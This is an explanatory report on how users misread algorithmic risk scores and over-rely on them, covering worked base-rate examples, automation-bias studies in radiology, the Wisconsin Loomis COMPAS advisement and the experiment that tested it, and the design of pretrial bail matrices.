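# Guidance for non-expert users of algorithmic decision systems: what it should say and whether it works

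## What a score says, how it is misread, and what over-reliance means

Algorithmic decision systems are computer programs that rate or sort cases for a person who then decides. A system might give a judge a risk category for a defendant, a police officer a list of faces resembling one in a photograph, a social worker a number for a family, a recruiter a ranking of applicants, or a doctor an alert about a patient. A score is the number, category or recommendation the system gives for one case. The people who act on scores usually know their own trade well but know much less about where the score came from, because somebody else built the system and they cannot inspect it. "Non-expert" refers only to that gap, so a radiologist with twenty years of practice can be a non-expert user.

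Agencies and vendors provide interpretation guides, which are documents or lessons that explain what a score means and how to act on it. The shortest are a line or two of warning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants were told in their instructions that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Longer guides include labels that list facts about a system's performance, manuals that explain each scale, and tutorials with practice cases. The longest are courses, such as the 20-hour AI-literacy programme that the physicians had completed in one of the trials reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Whether a guide helps depends on which mistakes the user would otherwise make, and the common misreadings are few and fairly specific.

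### From a case to a score

The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, an explainer for people who work in criminal justice, describes a made-up tool. A practitioner answers questions about a person's age at sentencing, juvenile record, employment and family support. Each answer scores 0 to 2 points, for a total of 0 to 8. Totals of 0 to 2 count as low risk, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 to 8 as high. A threshold is a score at which the category changes.

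The Bureau acknowledges that there is relatively little empirical guidance on how to choose the thresholds. It advises agencies to consider their resources, because labeling far more people high-risk than officers can supervise does not help them decide whom to supervise. Whether a person is labeled high-risk therefore depends partly on the agency's staffing.

A validation study links points to events by checking the predictions against known outcomes in a stated population. In the Bureau's example, a person has 6 points, and 60% of the people with that score in the validation study reoffended.

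### A tool that flags benefit claims

In a second made-up example, a benefits agency uses a tool to flag claims for checking. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are improper, so the base rate (the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome occurs) is 5%. The tool flags 40 of the 50 improper claims and 95 of the 950 proper ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 40 | 10 | 50 |
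| Proper | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool catches 80% of improper claims, clears 90% of proper ones and classifies 89.5% of all claims correctly. A caseworker who has heard any of these figures could easily conclude that a flagged claim is very probably improper. In fact 40 of the 135 flagged claims are improper, about 30%. The advertised figures of 80% and 90% start from claims whose true status somebody already knows. The caseworker starts from a flag and wants to know the status, and to get there she needs the base rate:

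(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

Suppose the agency moves the same software to an office where 200 claims in 1,000 are improper, and it still catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 160 improper claims and 80 proper ones, so two flags in three would be right. In a third office, with only 10 improper claims per 1,000, the same software would flag 8 improper claims and 99 proper ones, so about one flag in thirteen would be right.

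A flag from the original office is still useful. About 30% of flagged claims are improper, compared with 5% of all claims and a little over 1% of unflagged ones (10 of 865). A caseworker who opens the 135 flagged files will find 40 of the 50 improper claims without reading the other 865. But the flag is poor grounds for refusing payment. Someone who refused every flagged claim and paid the rest would decide 105 claims wrongly, compared with 50 for someone who paid every claim, though wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one are not equally serious.

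Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports a later validation study of 38,455 hospitalisations, in which 12% of the alerts were right and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians had not noticed how poorly it performed. They see alerts one patient at a time, but judging a model's calibration requires counting outcomes over many cases. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% have the outcome.

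### Rank taken for probability

Many tools report a rank, such as a decile score from 1 to 10 that shows where a case falls in a comparison group. A score of 9 puts the case between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so at least 80% of the group ranked lower. It does not mean that the predicted outcome has a 90% chance of happening.

The benefit figures illustrate how large the mistake can be. Of the 1,000 claims, 50 are improper, and each decile contains 100 claims. If the tool ranks claims sensibly, the tenth decile holds at least as many improper claims as the ninth, so the ninth can hold at most 25. A claim with a decile score of 9 therefore has at most a 25% chance of being improper, however good the tool is.

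Ranks do carry information about outcomes. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked the recidivism scale of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, on 16,303 probation cases and found that each decile score held about 10% of the cases and that the re-arrest rate rose with each step. But a score doesn't give the re-arrest rate itself, which the user has to look up. The rate behind a score can also shift with the local base rate when a tool is used in a new county, even if the tool still ranks people correctly.

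Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* lists the kinds of numbers a report might contain: a probability (a 46% chance of violent reoffending after five years), a percentile (the top 19% of offenders) or a ratio (2.3 times as likely as the typical offender). A percentile or ratio alone doesn't show how often the outcome happens. A ratio of 2.3 means a 46% chance of reoffending if the typical offender's rate is 20%, but a 4.6% chance if it is 2%.

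### Category labels taken at their everyday meaning

In a scoring system, "high risk" means that the total passed a threshold, but in ordinary speech it suggests that something is likely to happen, or at least likely enough to act on. The benefits agency could label all its flagged claims "high risk" without breaking any convention, even though seven in ten of them would be proper. Some printed reports make it easy to mistake a score for a likelihood. Northpointe's *Sample Risk Assessment COMPAS Results* puts the labels "Unlikely", "Probable" and "Highly Probable" along a set of decile scales.

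A guide that replaces a risk label with a percentage probably needs to do more to prevent misreading. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises an experiment with reports from the Static-99R, a risk tool for sexual offenders. Prospective jurors rated a high-scoring offender as more dangerous and more likely to reoffend when the report gave a category than when it gave numbers, so the label exaggerated the risk. But with numbers, they rated a low-scoring offender about as likely to reoffend as the high-scoring one, apparently because they did not take in the figures. People may also prefer labels. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* points to earlier research in which potential jurors found categories more useful than statistics.

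### A group frequency taken as a fact about one person

The Bureau of Justice Assistance runs into this problem in its own explainer. Of the people who scored 6 points, 60% reoffended. A person with 6 points also falls in the high category, and in another of the Bureau's illustrations 80% of that category reoffended. The Bureau then allows the reading that each individual in the category has an 80% chance of reoffending. But the same person can't have both a 60% and an 80% chance of reoffending. Both figures are group rates, and the rate depends on which group one picks.

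Using a group rate for a single case is reasonable. If a caseworker knows only that the tool flagged a claim, 30% is her best estimate. She goes wrong if she treats the 30% as a measurement of this claim, and so doesn't revise it after finding a payslip in the file that explains the discrepancy and that the tool never had.

### A proxy taken for the thing itself

Developers train and test a system on a recorded outcome, which is often a stand-in for the one the user cares about. Judges want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the New York study counted re-arrests. When ProPublica, a news organisation, checked the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, it counted new charges within two years, the benchmark the tool's makers had used. Some offences go undetected, and police arrest some people who have done nothing, so a score for re-arrest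 partly predicts how the police will act. In the benefits example, "improper" would in practice mean "found improper by an investigator", which depends on whose claims investigators examined in the past.

Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez describes, examined a commercial health algorithm using the records of 49,618 patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm selected patients for additional care and treated past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over Black patients who needed help. When the researchers simulated a version built on a direct measure of illness, the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

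The algorithm predicted cost accurately, so no doctor could have caught the problem by reading the scores more carefully. A user can correct the other misreadings alone with some arithmetic and a validation table, but for a proxy, someone who knows how the developers built the system has to write down what it predicts.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A user who misreads a score may follow it too readily. Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude. They connect over-reliance and under-reliance to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology.

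Researchers also distinguish two errors in using automated outputs. A caseworker who refuses one of the 95 proper claims because the tool flagged it makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. If she approves one of the 10 improper claims because the tool did not flag it, she makes an omission error. Both errors often result from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking of the evidence.

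The simplest way to count these errors is to compare the user's final decision with the output and the correct answer. But this method would count a caseworker's wrong refusal of a claim as over-reliance even if she had decided to refuse it before she saw that the tool had flagged it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter method, which other researchers proposed in 2023. Participants decide first, then see the output, then decide again. The researchers look only at cases where the first decision and the output disagreed, and check whether the participant gave up a right answer for a wrong output or kept a wrong answer when the output was right. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 had participants decide before and after seeing the output. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22, which limits how far the results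 apply to hospitals or courts.

A measure of over-reliance is of little use without a measure of under-reliance, whichever method is used. A warning that scared caseworkers into paying every flagged claim would prevent all 95 wrongful refusals, but it would also result in paying the 40 improper claims that the tool had correctly flagged.

### Why a trust questionnaire measures neither

Many studies, and many agencies after a training day, ask users how far they trust the system. The answers are easy to collect but can be a poor guide to whether users follow the system's advice. The clearest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group of 37, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all four opening conversations. In the fifth, 61% of this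 group still dropped their own answer and adopted the chatbot's. Yet they had noticed its errors, and in an exit survey a few minutes later they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

The 61% is not a rate of over-reliance. In the last conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student, and it was right for about half of all participants. The researchers had also picked a question on which the student felt unsure, and they estimated that around 40% of participants would have switched by chance. Still, most of the people who said they would not follow the chatbot's advice had just followed it.

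Other studies find a connection of varying strength. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found no significant correlation between trust and reliance in participants' overall decisions, whether the AI was right or wrong, but trust was associated with over-reliance in one part of the task, identifying the source of carbohydrate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked users to rate their trust after every decision and found that those with high trust were more likely to accept wrong recommendations next. Trust ratings are therefore informative, and frequent ones may help predict when someone is about to over-rely.

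Trust questionnaires measure trust, which is different from reliance. People rely on systems they distrust because it saves time or because the job requires it, and Raees and Papangelis add that a person can trust a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire also yields only one number per user, while over-reliance and under-reliance depend on which cases the user got wrong. For example, a caseworker could trust the benefits tool exactly as much as it deserves, accept 40 of its 135 flags, and still choose the wrong 40.

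### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Radiology*, May 2023), reports a much-cited experiment on how far professionals follow a wrong output. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

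| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, inexperienced readers got about one mammogram in five right, and even the most experienced got fewer than half right. The most experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced readers were also the most inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* helps to explain this by reporting that they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of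 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

These percentages probably overstate the problem in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The "very experienced" row is based on five people. The table also compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but does not show how the same radiologists would have read the same images unaided, so some of the gap may be due to right suggestions raising their scores.

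AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a later study, from July 2026, that did include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These were omission errors, whereas the readers in the Cologne experiment were shown a wrong category. Experience may protect people better than the 2023 figures suggest, at least on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. That study had only nine readers and 20 cases, so the result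 is suggestive at best.

AI support can be worth having even when users sometimes over-rely on it. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Some of those radiologists presumably followed wrong outputs too, but the correct outputs helped more than the wrong ones hurt. A guide that made radiologists suspicious of every output could reduce over-reliance and still leave more cancers undetected.

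## The written warning that accompanies COMPAS scores in Wisconsin courts

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in State v. Loomis that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, provided that any report containing the scores also includes a written warning about them. The justices explained in the judgment what they hoped this "written advisement" would achieve. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) later tested the advisement in an experiment, reported in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*.

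### What the sentencing judge saw and said

According to the judgment in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two of the less severe charges. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

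Before the hearing, the judge received a presentence investigation report, a background document on the defendant, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The risk part of the assessment was a chart with three bars, for pretrial recidivism, general recidivism and violent recidivism, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis was rated high-risk on all three.

The report already instructed readers to use the scores to identify people who could benefit from interventions and to choose which problems to work on during supervision. It also cautioned that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether the person goes to prison. The prosecutor still argued at the hearing that the high scores were factors in determining the sentence. The judge then described Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness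 of the crime, Loomis's history (including on supervision), and the risk assessment tools. Loomis received six years in prison, plus two and a half years for violating parole, as reported in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

The judge had a written caution against using the scores to decide on prison, but he still gave them as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. At a later hearing he said that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The supreme court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. He may well have been right, since the COMPAS report listed 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But his own account is weak evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*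 (2021) cites research suggesting that judges and other people often defer to automated advice without noticing. Similarly, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment denied that they would follow a chatbot they had just followed.

### The scale and the developer's guide

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the main version of COMPAS as 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest. The software turns the answers into decile scores, and the developer labels scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". Decile scores rank defendants against a comparison group, so "High" means roughly the top 30% of that group, regardless of how many people in the group reoffend.

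Two defendants with the same score can also pose very different risks. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of a man with previous violent convictions and a woman with no previous offences who both score 4, although the woman is far less likely to commit another crime. This can happen if the software ranks men against men and women against women. The State told the supreme court that Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS this way, but Loomis's side replied that nobody outside the company knew exactly how the tool treated gender.

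The choice of comparison group can change the label. Suppose a defendant's answers put him above 65% of a national sample of people under arrest, but above only 35% of a sample of prisoners. His score would be 7 ("Medium") in the first comparison and 4 ("Low") in the second. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that a sentencing court does not know whether the comparison population comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. In his view, showing judges the bar charts amounted to "mis-informing the court".

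The justices drew on the 2015 edition of the Practitioner's Guide published by Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS. In it, Northpointe explains that the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. It also explains that risk assessment "is about predicting group behavior" and does not predict what one individual will do. Practitioners would also need to know how to read the scores, but according to the legal scholar Leah Wisser, whom *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* cites, the whole section on understanding them disappeared from the guide at some point between 2012 and 2017.

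Some of the corrections department's own guidance for staff was more concrete than anything in the court's later warning. For example, the department pointed out that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will score medium or high on the violence scale even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who knows this will not take a high violence score as a sign of a violent past.

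The department also expected staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of mitigating or aggravating circumstances that the tool does not account for, and it encouraged them to override the score in those cases. The supreme court expected judges to use similar discretion. A reader can tell from the 10% figure roughly how often to depart from the score, but not in which cases.

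It is also much lower than the tool's error rate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS correctly predicted about 65% of the time whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. If 35 yes-or-no predictions in 100 are wrong, ten overrides can correct at most ten of them, and only if every override is right. More overrides would not necessarily be better, because many of the other errors were probably impossible to spot from the file.

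### What the court ordered

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, his sentence was based on data about groups, and the tool took gender into account. The justices rejected all three arguments. On the first, they noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed his inability to check how the scores were calculated. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 previous arrests, but he could not find out how much they had contributed to his score.

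The court then ruled that a judge may treat a COMPAS assessment as one relevant factor when diverting low-risk people from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of probation or supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

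These rules are hard to apply together. A judge might be undecided between probation and prison for two defendants whose cases are identical except for their scores. The judge may use the low score as a reason to keep the first defendant out of prison. For the second, the judge may consider the high score when asking whether supervision would be safe, and if it would not be, the remaining option is prison. The score has then made the difference between prison and probation, which the court forbids. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School, quoted in ProPublica's report, made much the same point. He praised the ruling as a sophisticated treatment of risk tools but expected that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a person much less likely to avoid prison.

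The court forbids judges to use the score to decide how severe a sentence should be. That rule would still be a problem if the court answered, as it might, that "determinative" means something stronger than tipping a close case. Perhaps the other factors have to justify a range of sentences, and the score may then help the judge choose within it, but that choice also decides how severe the sentence is. One concurring justice tried to clarify this by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A judge who considers a score and finds that it seems informative is still left unsure what to do with it.

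### How far, in which direction and for whom

The advisement must list the limits on use. The court also wanted it to contain five cautions, four about how far judges can trust the scores and one about the tool's purpose. A judge who sees a score of 8 would want to know whether to treat the risk as lower or higher than the score suggests, by how much, and for which defendants. The table paraphrases each caution and gives the correction a judge could work out from it.

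| Caution | Direction | Size | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores | Not given | Not given | All |
| Scores come from group data and can pick out high-risk groups, but no particular high-risk person | Not given | Not given | All |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS puts a disproportionate share of minority offenders in higher categories | Down, if the disproportion is an error | Not given | Minority defendants |
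| The comparison is with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming | Not given | Not given | All in Wisconsin |
| The developers meant COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, which corrections staff make, and not for sentencing | Less weight | Not given | All at sentencing |

Only the caution about minority offenders specifies both the direction of the error and the defendants affected, but a judge would struggle to act on it. If she took two points off every Black defendant's score, she would be using race in sentencing, and one of the concurring justices noted that defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced on that basis. The caution is also vaguer than the evidence the justices cited. ProPublica's analysis of Broward County scores found that COMPAS wrongly rated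 Black defendants as higher-risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the findings. The advisement omits both the size of the gap and the errors in favour of white defendants.

Even the cautions that don't indicate whether scores are too high or too low give a careful judge a reason to move back towards the estimate she would have made without the score. Suppose she would put a defendant's risk at 40% from the file alone, and 60% of people with his score reoffend. If she trusted the score completely, she would say 60%. The advisement gives her a reason to settle somewhere between the two figures, but no way of choosing where. It also doesn't mention that the same reasoning applies to low scores, where she should adjust the risk upwards. A reader who sees a list of the tool's faults next to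 a high score may simply conclude that the person is less dangerous.

The justices had no Wisconsin validation figures to report because nobody had collected them, which was not the justices' fault. But they could have used evidence from California, where a 2010 validation study by the state's corrections department had found that the general recidivism scale reached .70, the conventional standard, and that the violence scale fell short of it. The court could have advised judges to be more doubtful about the violence score than about the general one. Judges could follow that advice without understanding the formula.

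### The court's reasons and its critics

The justices thought that ignorance of a tool's limits was dangerous. They quoted the law professor Cecelia Klingele, who had warned that people in the criminal justice system are likely to misuse these tools unless they are fully aware of the limits. The justices thought the cautions would enable judges to "better assess the accuracy of the assessment" and decide how much weight to give it. They also saw a drawback in withholding the scores, since many criminal justice decisions otherwise depend on intuition or standard practice.

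The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not regard the list of cautions as final. If someone completed a Wisconsin validation study, the court wanted the warning either to drop the caution that no such study existed or to explain the results. Explaining the results would replace a vague doubt with information a judge could use, such as the reoffending rate of Wisconsin defendants at each score.

Critics doubt that such a warning can work. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) repeats two objections from the literature on the case: judges have little ability to evaluate risk tools, and the warning does nothing about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. One justice's concurring opinion supports the first objection. She wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem" in the case. Her colleagues had repeatedly asked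 the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without comment. The justices were still unsure how COMPAS worked after full argument, so a trial judge is unlikely to learn it from the warning's five bullet points.

The same justice would have gone beyond a warning and required the sentencing judge to evaluate, on the record, the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. That would at least show whether the judge had understood the cautions, but it would also require judges to make an evaluation in every such case that the supreme court had found difficult in this one.

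Anchoring is a question about behaviour, and legal argument cannot settle how strong it is or whether a warning weakens it.

### The experiment

Engel and Grgić-Hlača recruited 878 lay people in the United States who had served on juries. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the basic design, they first decided without the machine's prediction and then saw it. They estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, reported their confidence, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers also varied the warning and the setting. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the results.

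| What participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Risk estimates and confidence changed; bail decisions did not, and participants got no better at identifying who reoffended |
| Warnings in easily accessible language | Essentially the same |
| Additional information that the machine's predictions were not very accurate | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision before the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
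| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | No change in the results |
| Feedback on what defendants had gone on to do, and incentives for getting it right | A small effect, with weak statistical support |
| Feedback, incentives and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less often, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The participants evidently noticed the warnings, since their estimates and confidence changed. The warnings' lack of effect on bail may be because it is a yes-or-no decision. Someone who refuses bail at any risk above 60% will still refuse if their estimate falls from 80% to 70%. If that is what happened, a warning might have more effect on the length of a prison sentence, where a small change in the estimate can add or remove a few months. The experiment did not test sentence length, although the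 Wisconsin warning is meant for sentencing.

The machine advice may also have had little influence, so even a warning that removed all of that influence would have changed decisions little. In an earlier experiment without warnings, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that machine advice had only a small effect on lay people's bail decisions (*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*).

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who writes warnings. When the researchers finally got participants to follow the advice less, they reduced their use of the better advice more than their use of the worse advice. They became more prone to what the previous section calls under-reliance.

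A general warning has little chance of improving accuracy. In Dressel and Farid's study, 400 online participants read 50 short descriptions each and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. If a participant and COMPAS disagreed about 25 of 100 defendants, these rates would mean that both were right about 51, both were wrong about 24, only COMPAS was right about 14, and only the participant was right about 11. Someone who always followed COMPAS would get 65 right, and someone who always ignored it would get 62. A warning that makes people generally more or less willing to follow the tool only moves them between those two figures. To get 76 right, someone would have to be able to tell which disagreements COMPAS was right about and follow it only in those.

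This probably also explains why telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate did not help. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every defendant, so it cannot help anyone tell when the tool is right and when it is wrong. The result suggests that adding a percentage would not be enough to repair the Wisconsin advisement. Information about particular kinds of case, such as the corrections department's note on young offenders with no violent record, might help people make that distinction, but the experiment does not show whether it would in practice.

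### What former jurors can show about judges

The participants had sat on juries, so their experience was slightly more relevant to courts than that of an ordinary online sample. But they were lay people judging past cases, and their answers affected nobody's liberty. A judge hears lawyers argue, sees the defendant and has sentenced many people before. Judges also do more than predict. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), in which lay people assessed the likelihood of re-arrest, treats the difference between predicting re-arrest and deciding to incarcerate as a separate research question. Engel and Grgić-Hlača asked for both an estimate and a decision, so their experiment is more relevant to courts than one that measured only predictions.

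It is unclear whether the warnings would help judges more or less than they helped the participants. They might help judges more, because judges have the time and the duty to think about them and know what a presentence report usually looks like. They might help less, because judges see the same five cautions on every COMPAS report and could easily stop reading them, whereas the participants were seeing them for the first time. Judges also rarely learn systematically what happened to the people they sentenced, and the researchers had to add that kind of feedback before they saw even a small effect on decisions. The experiment is good evidence that the court's wording alone does not make ordinary, attentive readers better at using a score, but it is weaker evidence about how much Wisconsin judges rely on COMPAS, with or without the warning.

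The researchers also tested the warning without the duty to give independent reasons. That duty may be the stronger half of what the court ordered, because an appeal court can check whether a judge gave reasons but not whether the judge heeded a warning. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes State v. Bolstad, a 2021 case in which the Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed a sentencing decision. The trial court had not explicitly considered the gravity of the offence, the defendant's character and rehabilitative needs, and the protection of the public. Wisconsin judges had to explain their sentences long before reports included COMPAS scores, so Bolstad is weak evidence about the advisement itself. A judge can also meet the duty in full while giving the score more weight than he realises. The judge who sentenced Loomis gave several reasons besides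 COMPAS, and the supreme court found them sufficient.

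## Wording and presenting risk scores for bail decisions

A bail judge usually has much less time than a sentencing judge to work out what a score means. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) covers four large US criminal courts, where staff estimated that a hearing takes from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, most often five. In that time the judge decides whether to jail someone who is still legally innocent or release them, and on what conditions. The judge must consider how likely the person is to return to court and whether they threaten public safety in the meantime. Eleven states use risk tools statewide for this decision, as do 228 counties in other states.

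The Loomis advisement gave judges reasons to doubt a score but didn't explain how to adjust for them. Guidance for bail judges is often far more directive and recommends a decision.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

The best-studied bail tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013. It uses nine factors about age and criminal history, but not race or gender (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge sees two six-level scores, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

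The recommendation comes from a matrix, a grid that matches each pair of scores to a decision or a level of supervision. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local stakeholders such as the court, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together. The scores follow the same formula everywhere, but a defendant who scores 4 on both scales could get a monthly phone call in one county and weekly visits in another.

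Each cell of the grid therefore combines a prediction with a policy choice. A validation study can measure how often people with those scores miss court, but how much supervision that justifies depends on what the county can afford and how many missed hearings it will tolerate. If the grid shows only the recommendation, a judge who disagrees with it can't tell whether she disagrees with the prediction or the policy.

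Policy can shape a recommendation more than the risk score does. In *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023) collected matrices from 29 Indiana counties that all used the same risk tool. The matrices gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score. Based on how often judges typically follow such recommendations, they estimated that the risk assessment explains only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions. An Indiana judge who thinks she is following a statistical prediction may therefore mostly be following county policy on how serious the charge is.

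Counties also have to fill in their first grid partly by guesswork, because they don't know their own success rates until they have used the PSA and counted the results. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for counties that adopt the PSA, advises them to start with the rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the tool, and to revise the grid later. In those places, the success rate for people who scored 1 on both scales was about 90%.

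The official advice on matrices has changed. Early users had a "Decision Making Framework" that could recommend detention or money bail. In 2018 the foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, replaced it with a Release Conditions Matrix, which applies only after the judge has decided to release the person. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, from the same organisation as the guide, tells counties to remove detention and money bail from any matrix and to stop raising the supervision level automatically for serious charges. It also advises against using orange and red, because most people succeed even in the cells those colours would mark. The guide still lets a county suggest that judges consider a higher level for certain violent charges, though in a five-minute hearing a printed suggestion may work much like an automatic increase.

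### Colorado's highest category

Some counties use tools that sort people into risk categories. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) Administration, Scoring, and Reporting Manual, Version 1* (2013) lists twelve items that are together worth up to 82 points and divides the total scores into four categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
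|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0–17 | 18–37 | 38–50 | 51–82 |
| Public safety rate | 91% | 80% | 69% | 58% |
| Court appearance rate | 95% | 85% | 77% | 51% |

The public safety rate is the share of people with no new charges filed against them. In the highest category, more than half of the defendants had no new charges and about half appeared in court. The manual numbers its categories and never calls the fourth one "high risk", but a judge who hears "category 4 out of 4" will probably interpret it that way.

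Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, part of a set of standards for risk tools in criminal justice, uses Colorado's four risk categories to illustrate a common mistake. Users may assume that the categories divide the range from 0% to 100% equally, so that category 4 means a 75% to 100% chance of failure. The actual rates in that category were 42% for new charges and 49% for missed court dates. The same assumption is even less accurate for the federal pretrial tool, which has five levels. A user might expect a failure rate above 80% at the top level, but 35% of defendants at that level missed court or were rearrested.

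The phrase "public safety rate" can also mislead readers. A new filing of any kind, however petty, counts against the rate, so the remaining 42% did not all endanger somebody.

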